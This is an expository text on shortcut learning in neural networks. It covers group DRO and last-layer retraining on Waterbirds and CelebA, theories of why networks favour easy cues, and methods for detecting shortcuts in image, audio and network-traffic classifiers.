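Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it in the ordinary way. On test pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The low worst-group accuracy barely affects the average because the researchers weighted each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that data, so a network that got every one of them wrong would lose only about 1.2 points. In the test set itself, half the birds of each kind are on land, because otherwise the small groups would have too few pictures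 to measure their accuracy.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues changed the training objective. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, replaces the average loss over all pictures with the largest of the groups' average losses:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L_g for the average loss on group g. Improving further on landbirds in forests no longer helps if the network does worse on another group.

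Computing every group's loss before each step would be slow. The program instead keeps a weight q_g for each group and updates it during training. The four weights always add up to 1. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and then a picture from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η·ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the picture and η is a step size.
3. Divide all four weights by their sum.
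4. Change the network as in ordinary gradient descent, but multiply the change by q_g.

Suppose all four groups start with a weight of 0.25, η is 0.5, and the program picks a picture of a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. The group's weight becomes 0.25 × exp(1) = 0.68. The four weights add up to 1.43, and dividing by this sum gives 0.475 for waterbirds on land and 0.175 for each of the others. The program multiplies the change to the network by 0.475. If the next picture is a landbird on land with a loss of 0.1, its group's weight rises only to 0.182. For gradients of the same size, that picture would change the network less than half as much as the first.

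Picking the group first also changes how often a waterbird on land comes up, from about one picture in 86 in ordinary training to one step in four.

Group DRO works well only with strong *regularisation*, measures that stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly. A ResNet-50 can fit all 4,795 pictures, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Once the loss is close to zero on every picture, the largest group loss is too, so group DRO can barely reduce it further, even though the network may still fail on new pictures of waterbirds on land.

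Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds of regularisation on Waterbirds: penalising large weights 10,000 times as strongly as usual, and stopping training after a single pass through the data.

| Regularisation | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass only | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Regularisation made ordinary training much worse. A network that cannot fit every picture has to make some mistakes, and mistakes on the rarest group raise the average loss least. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average, so concentrating mistakes in the rarest group no longer keeps the loss low.

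With standard regularisation, group DRO scored 17 points higher than ordinary training on Waterbirds, but both methods scored 41.1% on CelebA, the paper's second dataset. The paper describes group DRO as no better than ordinary training in this setting, which is true of CelebA but not of Waterbirds. CelebA's training set has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. A model can use gender as a shortcut because only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men.

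Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of pictures in the group and C is a constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training still favours the small group even when its training loss is slightly lower. Together with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

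### Giving every group the same weight

A simpler remedy is to show the network each group equally often, without the changing weights. With the best settings found for each method, this rebalancing reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, against 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. On MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words signal contradiction, rebalancing did worse than ordinary training, with a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% against 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

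Weighting groups equally does not guarantee equal results, because some groups are harder to fit. Other fixed weights may not help either. Suppose a network has three possible settings. The first gives losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, the second gives 1 and 0, and the third gives 0.6 on both. Training with group DRO would lead to the third, because its worst loss is lowest. Under any fixed weighting, the first or second setting has an average loss of 0.5 or less, so the third never has the lowest average. Sagawa and colleagues use a similar example to show that group DRO and fixed weighting can differ for neural networks. For simpler models with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, they prove that suitable weights always exist, but finding them is as hard as minimizing the worst group's loss directly.

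Discarding pictures from the larger groups can also balance the data. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a study by Idrissi and colleagues in which ordinary training on equally sized groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds. The smallest of the four groups has 56 pictures, so a balanced set can contain at most 224, less than 5% of the training data. Reaching that accuracy with so few pictures suggests that much of what the network needed to recognise birds came from its pretraining.

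### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues first trained a network on the full, unbalanced dataset without changing the data or the objective. The last layer of such a network computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the earlier layers' outputs, using learned weights. The researchers then replaced this layer with a new one trained on a small, balanced set of pictures, keeping the earlier layers fixed. This second stage is logistic regression, with the earlier layers' outputs as inputs in place of the pneumonia patients' findings.

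They built the balanced set from validation data, which researchers normally set aside for choosing training settings. They kept every example from the smallest group and randomly drew equally many from each of the others. They trained the new layer on ten such sets, each with a new random draw, and averaged the resulting weights. They also added a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, so that unneeded inputs can be left out.

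The table compares worst-group accuracies on four datasets. In CivilComments, a model has to classify online comments as toxic or neutral, and the cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Groups cut to equal size | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | not given |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
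| New last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Replacing the last layer worked about as well as group DRO on three of the datasets and slightly worse on MNLI. It also takes much less computation. Once the network has computed its internal numbers for each picture, training the new layer takes minutes even on 1.2 million pictures, while group DRO usually requires training the whole network several times to find good settings. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background still helps identify the bird in most of the pictures in that average.

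The comparison with group DRO is slightly uneven, because the new layer trains on validation data that group DRO uses only to choose settings. Based on the proportions Sagawa and colleagues give, the Waterbirds validation set should have about 1,200 pictures, including roughly 140 of waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as in the training set. SSA is a fairer comparison because it also trains on the validation data. It scored lower than the new last layer on Waterbirds (89.0%) but slightly higher on CelebA (89.8%) and MNLI (76.6%). Kirichenko and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer on the original training data works significantly worse than using new examples.

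### What the network had already learned

A new last layer can only recombine what the layers below it compute, so its success implies that the network had already learned to recognise the birds but had given this information too little weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly by showing networks the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Training pictures | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
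|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognised birds on grey almost as well as one trained only on grey backgrounds. The researchers also found that a network's score for a Waterbirds picture is approximately the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone, much as in the two-input model of a cue and a core feature. Suppose a gull adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network answers "landbird". On grey, the score is 2 and the answer is right. If a new last layer halves the effect of the background, the total becomes 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the answer is again right.

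Pretraining explains part of this result, since the networks were trained on all of ImageNet before Waterbirds. But the researchers report similar results for networks trained from scratch on other datasets. They also cite a later study by Izmailov and colleagues (2022), which found that ordinary training produced internal features about as useful as those from group DRO. If so, much of group DRO's benefit on such datasets may come from the last layer too.

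### Group labels in place of designed features

In most of the earlier cases, a person had to turn knowledge of the cue into a calculation, such as subtracting the average from a speech signal or measuring how many words two sentences share. Group DRO and last-layer retraining instead need a group label for each example. A person can label a picture's background "land" or "water" without defining water in terms of pixels, so these methods can be used for cues that are easy to see but hard to compute.

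However, someone has to make labels for each dataset, whereas a formula like mean subtraction works on any new recording. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, or 162,770 labels for CelebA. Last-layer retraining needs them only for the validation set. Some methods try to infer the groups, for example by treating the pictures a first network gets wrong as the exceptions, but Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all of these still use group labels to choose their settings. They cite a follow-up by Qiu and colleagues (2023) that reduces the need for labels by retraining the last layer on randomly withheld training examples and giving more weight to those with a high loss.

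The labels need not be perfect, but someone still has to suspect an attribute related to the shortcut. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

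### Why the easier cue wins

If a network can learn both the bird and the background, something in training must favour the background. One explanation is *simplicity bias*, a tendency to use simple features even when more complex ones predict the label equally well or better. Shah and colleagues (2020) demonstrated an extreme form of it with pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which can be told apart with a linear rule. The bottom half showed an object that was harder to classify, such as a car or a truck. When both halves always agreed with the label in training, the networks used only the digit. Their accuracy was 0% on pictures in which the two halves disagreed.

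That experiment used a cue with no exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated it with and without exceptions, then trained a new classifier on the networks' internal numbers. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, this classifier could recover the harder feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. With a perfect match, it still worked well if the bottom half showed digits or clothing, but not if it showed cars and trucks. Simplicity bias can therefore prevent a network from learning the core feature, but in these tests it did so only when the cue was both perfect and much easier to learn than the core feature. In the other cases, the network learned the core feature but failed to use it.

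Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) studied a related mechanism called *gradient starvation*. With the logistic loss, the push from an example is 1/(1 + exp(s)), where s is the score in favour of the correct answer. At the start of training, s is 0, so the push from every example is 0.5. Suppose the network then learns the background, which gives s = 4 for the 95% of pictures where it matches and s = −4 for the rest. The push falls to 0.018 for each matching picture and rises to 0.982 for each exception. The average push towards learning the bird is then 0.95 × 0.018 + 0.05 × 0.982 = 0.066, less than a seventh of its original value. About three-quarters of this comes from the exceptions, and if there were none, the average would be only 0.018.

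*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar, June 2026) proves that a cue can suppress a harder feature in this way. In its model, each example has d inputs, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two inputs, +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither of these inputs predicts the label by itself, so a network has to combine them. The third input is the cue, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining inputs are random.

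The theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent from small random weights on new examples at every step. Its main assumption is that λ shrinks faster than 1/ln d as the number of inputs, d, grows, so exceptions become extremely rare. When the network has trained for about as long as it would need to learn XOR without the cue, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on the exceptions. The weights on the cue grow exponentially at first. Once they are large, the loss on a typical example is almost zero, and the weights for XOR nearly stop growing.

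The outcome seems to differ if the share of exceptions, λ, stays fixed. For this case, the paper offers simulations and a calculation for a single idealised neuron. The cue's weight stops growing when the score it produces reaches γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ), and the XOR weight then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)γ. This rate is 0.40 if 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the cue after about 13, 59 and 400 units of training time. In the simulations, some neurons eventually learned XOR while others kept the cue. A last layer could easily reweight neurons divided in this way, but the paper does not prove that the same division occurs in larger networks.

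*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* studies this question using the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output for another. The kernel splits the network's output into patterns that the network learns at different speeds. The paper's proofs cover linear networks, for which the kernel is proportional to the dot product of the two inputs. They also assume that the examples form round clusters and that the network minimises squared error.

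The formulas are simplest when the cluster centres are at right angles and one unit from the origin. If a cluster contains a share π of the examples, and every cluster has variance v, the network learns that cluster's pattern at a speed proportional to v + π. After training, the pattern has a weight of π/(v + π). For a cluster of typical examples with a share of 95% and a cluster of exceptions with 5%, this gives:

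| Variance | Speed, typical | Speed, exceptions | Final weight, typical | Final weight, exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

With tight clusters, the network learns the exceptions 16 times more slowly than the typical examples, but the two patterns end up with almost the same weight. With scattered clusters, it learns both at similar speeds, but the typical pattern ends up with ten times the weight of the other, and longer training would not change that. The paper argues that real pictures form scattered clusters.

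This differs from the explanation by Nagarajan and colleagues, who traced part of the problem to the max-margin classifier. The kernel paper finds that the preference for the larger cluster can persist even when training penalises large outputs, so the max-margin effect is not the only cause. Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed as a remedy for gradient starvation, uses such a penalty. In a small convolutional network trained on Waterbirds, maps of the patterns with the highest speeds also highlighted the background, although such maps are uncertain evidence.

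These results describe mechanisms that can produce a shortcut, but none of the proofs covers a large network that has already learned about birds from ImageNet. In all of them, exceptions are important because once the network has learned the background, most of the training signal for learning the bird comes from a few pictures of waterbirds in forests.

### Where the shortcut is in the network

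Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found that the shortcut is spread across the whole network, even though retraining only the last layer is successful. They divided each of four kinds of network into six blocks, with the final layer as the last block. They trained some blocks on pictures with a cue and the others on pictures where the cue predicted nothing, then measured the error on pictures of the second kind.

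In their version of Waterbirds, 127 out of every 128 training pictures had a background that matched the bird, and the rest had a random one. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures had an error rate of 18.2%, compared with 2.1% for one trained entirely on random backgrounds. When the last layer learned from random backgrounds and the five blocks below it learned from matching ones, the gap shrank by about 67%, which leaves an error rate of roughly 7.4%. In the other three networks, the gap shrank by between 67% and 80%.

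In the reverse experiment, the lower five blocks learned from random backgrounds and only the last layer learned from matching ones. Less than 1% of the extra error remained in any of the networks, so the last layer gives the background too much weight only after the lower layers have made it prominent. Tsoy and Konstantinov describe this as two processes, in which the earlier layers mainly encode the cue and the later ones mainly lose the core feature.

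Retraining the last layer can repair most of the damage even though the lower layers helped to cause it. But between a fifth and a third of the extra error remained, so the features had also become somewhat worse. Kirichenko and colleagues saw no such loss on Waterbirds, where a network with a new last layer reached 92.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 91.9% for a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The two results do not contradict each other, because the cue in Waterbirds had more exceptions and they measured a different kind of accuracy.

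Which layers encode the cue also depends on the cue itself. When Tsoy and Konstantinov added a small digit to the corner of each picture as a watermark, the networks encoded it in relatively early layers. On CelebA, the networks encoded the cue mostly in the block just before the last layer. The researchers conclude that methods that adjust particular layers have to suit the dataset and the type of network.

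### Waterbirds compared with natural datasets

A pasted background may be an unusually easy shortcut to fix. The bird and the background occupy separate pixels, and their effects on the score add up. The background is also a single known cue with two values. Researchers can create as many exceptions as they need for validation and testing, whereas CelebA has a fixed number of blond men. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that choosing good settings would be harder and less reliable if the validation set were as unbalanced as the training set.

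The results on CelebA count against this objection. The link between gender and hair colour was already in the photographs, and gender affects the same face and hair that the network has to process, but a new last layer still raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%, a larger gain than on Waterbirds. The language datasets support the objection, because the best methods in the table still misclassified 22% of the worst group on MNLI and 30% on CivilComments. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with the cue, since average accuracy on MNLI was only about 82%.

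Kirichenko and colleagues also applied their method to networks trained on ImageNet. On a version with nine broad classes, a ResNet-50 whose last layer was trained on the original pictures correctly classified 92% of objects on a black background but 86% of those on randomly chosen backgrounds. They then retrained the last layer on pictures that Xiao and colleagues (2020) had made by combining objects and backgrounds at random. This improved accuracy on both kinds of background and lowered it only slightly on the original pictures. The method therefore also works for backgrounds in a large natural collection, although it again relied on artificial pictures.

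Retraining the last layer was much less effective against texture. Doing so on repainted ImageNet pictures raised the network's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the repainted pictures raised shape bias to 81.4%. Retraining the last layer on a mixture of original and repainted pictures was a better compromise, with an accuracy of 74.5% and a shape bias of 30.6%. A network can learn a cat's fur and outline from the same pixels, and a new last layer can separate the two only as far as the layers below already have.

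## Why shortcuts escape the usual tests, and which tests find them

Every picture in Waterbirds has a label for the background, so researchers can score the rare combinations of bird and background separately. Most datasets have no such labels, and developers judge a model by its average accuracy on a random held-out sample, which contains the same cue as the training data.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender trained a network to recognise tumours in microscope pictures from two hospitals, whose pictures differ in colour. One hospital supplied 98% of the tumour pictures and the other 98% of the healthy ones. The network classified 99% of the held-out pictures correctly, but only 55.3% of the pictures in a test set where colour no longer predicted the answer.

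### Five exceptions in 500 pictures

The held-out sample did contain exceptions, but only four among 200 pictures, too few to affect the score much. Suppose that 1% of a dataset's pictures break the correlation, and that a model classifies 95% of the others correctly. Its overall accuracy is 94.85% if it is right on 80% of the exceptions, and 94.45% if it is right on only 40% of them. In a test of 500 pictures, that is a difference of two correct answers, while chance alone typically changes the total by about five.

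A tester who can recognise the exceptions could score them separately, but a test of 500 pictures contains only about five. A model with 80% accuracy on exceptions gets exactly three out of five right 20% of the time, and a model with 40% accuracy does so 23% of the time, so a score of three barely helps the tester distinguish them. About one in eight tests of this size contains two exceptions or fewer.

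Seventeen exceptions would be enough to tell the two models apart. If a model's accuracy on exceptions is p, its chance of getting k out of n right is

C(n, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from n. Suppose the tester takes 11 or more correct answers out of 17 as a sign of 80% accuracy, and fewer as a sign of 40%. Adding up the chances shows that this rule misjudges the weaker model 3.5% of the time and the stronger one 3.8% of the time.

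A random sample of 1,700 pictures contains 17 exceptions on average, but a 95% chance of getting at least 17 requires about 2,400 pictures. Measuring the accuracy on exceptions to within ten percentage points could require 96 exceptions, or about 9,600 pictures. Someone who already suspects the cue can collect 17 exceptions directly. But if the data contain no exceptions, as in the early COVID-19 collections, a random sample of any size will also contain none.

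### Equal scores, different models

A larger test set from the same source as the training data still cannot distinguish between models that do equally well on it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models with similar held-out scores.

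Suppose the core feature x1 and the cue x2 are each +1 or −1 and always agree. A model's score is w1·x1 + w2·x2. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 then give the same score on every example as weights of 0.3 and 0.7. If the cue reverses, the model with more weight on the core feature is always right, and the other is always wrong.

Choices developers make for convenience, such as the size of the training steps, can determine which model they get. Ye and colleagues note that large steps favour simple patterns shared by many examples, while small steps make complex patterns easier to learn.

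D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which a model needs the shortcut to get the best held-out score. They cite a skin-cancer network that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have used information the picture does not show, so a network that ignored the ink would score lower. All well-trained copies of such a network should have the same fault, while copies from an underspecified training procedure can have different faults.

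To look for such differences, the researchers trained copies that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then ran three kinds of *stress tests*: comparing accuracy between groups, testing on shifted data, and editing single inputs to see whether the output changed as it should. Copies with similar held-out scores behaved differently under these tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Underspecification may also explain why two teams' BERT models scored so differently on HANS.

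This method can miss a shortcut that every copy has learned, because the copies' results then match. It also needs a stress test that involves the cue the shortcut uses. If the copies differ, one copy's results are a poor guide to the next copy's, even when developers train both on the same data with the same code.

### What each test requires

Some tests need a named cue, while others need only a general assumption about how shortcuts behave.

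| Test | What the tester has to suspect | What it can miss | What can cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use data from another source | That the new source lacks the cue | A cue that both sources share | Harder cases at the new source |
| Remove or swap the cue | The cue itself | Any other cue | Damage from the edit |
| Train on the cue alone | The cue itself | A cue that works only in combination | A cue that the full model ignores |
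| Find examples learned early | That the cue is easier than the core feature | A cue that is hard to learn | Examples that are easy for good reasons |
| Cluster errors or explanations | No particular cue, but someone must recognise it | A cue that forms no clear group | A harmless trait that the group shares |

Testing on data from another source can reveal a cue nobody has thought of, but a drop in accuracy does not identify the cause, which was a problem in the chest X-ray studies. It helps to change one condition at a time, as one dataset in a recent study of network traffic does.

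### Packet fields in encrypted traffic

Network operators use classifiers to tell which app or malicious program produced a stream of data. Encryption hides the content, but the packets that carry the data contain readable fields, such as addresses, port numbers and timestamps. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched 19 public datasets for fields that could serve as shortcuts.

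They ranked the fields by their statistical link to the label, without training a classifier. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing a field reduces uncertainty about the label. Suppose two apps send equally many packets, and a field equals 1 in 90% of one app's packets and 10% of the other's. Knowing the field reduces the uncertainty about the app from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

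A serial number that is different for every packet would score a full bit, because each number occurs with only one app. But it would score just as high if someone shuffled the labels. The researchers therefore used an adjusted score:

(I − E) / (max(H_field, H_label) − E)

Here I is the mutual information, E is its average after shuffling the labels, and H is the uncertainty about the field or the label. The serial number scores 0 because I equals E. In a large dataset, E is close to zero for the two-valued field, so that field still scores about 0.53.

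Addresses and ports ranked high in all three tasks the researchers studied. The researchers argue that a high score is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses a field as a shortcut, because any such field must share information with the label. However, a high score is not always necessary. Two fields can determine the label together even if neither predicts it alone, as in the XOR model, and a ranking of single fields would miss them.

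Wang and colleagues then measured how much a decision tree and a pretrained neural network called NetMamba depended on suspected fields in six datasets. When they set the addresses and ports to zero, NetMamba's accuracy fell on every dataset, by 1.4 to 10.3 percentage points.

The result for another field, the server's name, depended on how the researchers removed it. On one dataset of app traffic sent through a virtual private network, NetMamba's accuracy was 96.2% with all fields, 97.8% when they set the name to zero, and 91.4% when they replaced it with random values. A tester who tried only random values would report a shortcut that the other test does not support. Setting the name to zero raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six datasets, although the researchers write that removing addresses or server names consistently lowered accuracy.

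Reliance on a field also depended on the model. On the same dataset, setting the packets' sequence numbers to zero lowered NetMamba's accuracy by 10.5 points and the decision tree's by only 1.4. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, therefore first searches the data for cues and then tests which of them the trained model uses. Like the ranking of fields, a bias-only model shows that a cue is available but not that another model relies on it.

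The traffic study also compared the same apps on two networks, a stable one at 100 megabits per second and an unstable one at 10. One field, the amount of data a device is ready to receive, had very different distributions on the two networks. Their divergence was 2.36, where 0 means identical, compared with 0.06 for the length of the data in a packet. The apps were the same, so the difference probably came from the network. A classifier that relied on this field could therefore fail on a slower connection, but the comparison did not test this.

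### Mistakes from early training

If a cue is easier to learn than the core feature, a network should learn the examples that fit the cue before it learns the exceptions. Wang and colleagues mention two methods based on this idea. One trains an auxiliary model that concentrates on easy examples, and the other clusters examples early in training. Delzer and Bender describe Just Train Twice, which treats a first model's mistakes as the exceptions and gives them more weight when training the final model.

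In the two-input example at the start, this works perfectly after one step of training, because the model's mistakes are then exactly the exceptions. With more training the mistakes disappear, even though the model still gives the cue some weight, so the tester has to look at the right moment.

Mislabelled pictures can also look like exceptions, because a model that has learned a sensible rule will disagree with the wrong label. This matters for CelebA, whose labels contain known errors. The assumption that the cue is the easier feature is also less safe for CelebA, because a person's gender is harder to recognise than a watermark or a plain background.

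### Five planted sounds

Clustering sorts a model's errors or explanations into groups, and a person then has to work out what each group means. That can be difficult even when the groups are clear. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that a group of errors may come from one cue, from several, or from pictures that lack evidence for the right answer.

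In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tried to automate part of this work by having language models describe the patterns. They chose five target sounds and gave each a companion sound, such as laughter for applause. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips that contained the companion and another on target clips without it. Each dataset had 500 clips per class, with 10% set aside for testing.

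Each figure in the table is the average of the share of target clips the classifier recognised and the share of other clips it rejected. Guessing would give 50%.

| Target and companion | Trained with companion, tested with it | Trained with companion, tested without it | Trained without companion, tested with it | Trained without companion, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | 80.1% | 89.9% |
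| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | 82.1% | 85.6% |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | 84.5% | 76.2% |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | 81.3% | 80.7% |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | 82.9% | 82.9% |

The researchers counted a shortcut as learned if a classifier trained with the companion did significantly worse when tested without it. This was true of every pair except the dog and the clock. The clips of other sounds were the same in both tests, so the whole drop came from the target clips. For liquid, the average fell by 26.8 points, so the share of liquid clips the classifier recognised fell by about 54 percentage points.

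The evidence for the wind shortcut is weaker. Even the classifier trained without wind did 8.3 points better on bird clips that contained wind, so those clips may have been easier. That difference could account for nearly half of the 17.6-point drop.

To find out what each classifier relied on, a program silenced short stretches of a clip and recorded how the output changed. It kept the most important tenth of the clip, and six models that process both sound and language described what remained. Another language model then listed the sounds that recurred in the descriptions of 30 clips per class. The program kept a sound if at least three of the six models supported it.

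This procedure identified laughter, male speech and speaking as the shortcuts in three of the four classifiers that had learned one. For the fourth, whose shortcut was wind, it identified only a "continuous sound". It did not report a clock for the dog classifier, and Bolaños and colleagues count no false alarms.

That count covers only the planted sounds. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the procedure also reported a beep and an explosion. The researchers attribute the beep to music that the program had cut off abruptly, and the explosion to applause that the language models had misidentified. A tester who did not know the planted sounds would have had to investigate both. The procedure would probably miss a cue present throughout a recording, such as the effect of a microphone, because no part of the recording would stand out.

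### Clustering with ten exceptions

Delzer and Bender tested what happens when exceptions are scarce. Besides the tissue pictures, they used coloured squares, two sets of celebrity photographs and pictures of ovarian follicles. Every dataset except the follicles had 800 training pictures and 200 *validation* pictures, which developers use to choose a model's settings. The smallest groups had eight training pictures and two validation pictures each.

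The researchers used SpRAy, the method that had separated horse pictures with and without the tag, to group the pictures by the cue. It worked almost perfectly for the squares, where the cue was a bright or dark background. It did worse on photographs of smiling and unsmiling people, where the cue was how bold a watermark was. Of the 30 pictures it grouped as unsmiling people with a bold watermark, only six belonged there.

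For hair colour, where the cue was gender, the researchers could not get usable groups, and the pictures often grouped by background colour instead. Some tissue pictures formed a group because a black bar covered part of the image. These traits may have been additional shortcuts, since the black bar happened to appear in only one class, but the researchers had no labels to check this. Even where SpRAy worked, they usually had to try many settings and then outline the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have done the same.

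They also compared methods for correcting the networks once the groups are known. The table shows the average of the four groups' accuracies, for the versions of the data in which both classes had a rare group, and for the follicles.

| Method | Squares | Smiling | Blond hair | Tissue | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 72.5% |
| New last layer | 52.1% | 57.5% | 73.1% | 63.2% | 82.7% |
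| Group DRO | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| Suppressing the cue's direction | 78.6% | 65.9% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| Penalising sensitivity to that direction | 79.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| Adding edited pictures | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

The last method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, edits each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If it has not, the edited picture joins the training data with its original label. The method creates new exceptions without group labels and gave the best result in six of the nine datasets, counting both versions of each.

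The comparison favours this method, however, and Bender was the first author of the paper that introduced it. The teacher, a second network, was trained on balanced data that the other methods did not receive. Last-layer retraining had to reuse training pictures instead of new ones, with only eight per group in most datasets. The networks usually classified these pictures perfectly already, so there was little error left to correct.

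When groups from SpRAy replaced the true ones, the results became erratic. With a penalty on sensitivity to the cue's direction, the score fell from 68.7% to 57.0% on the smiling pictures but rose from 79.6% to 86.8% on the squares. The improvement on the squares, despite slightly worse labels, suggests that chance played a large part in choosing the settings.

With two validation pictures in a group, this is hard to avoid. A network with 40% accuracy on a group gets both pictures right 16% of the time. Among 20 such networks with independent errors, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets both right. In one version of the hair-colour data, suppressing the cue near the network's input gave the highest validation accuracy, but suppressing it in a middle layer gave the highest test accuracy.

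*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) avoids group labels. It divides a network's internal activity into components and uses gradients on held-out pictures to find the ones that carry the cue. Suppressing these components substantially improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA without further training. The cues in both datasets are well known, so researchers could check whether the method had found them.
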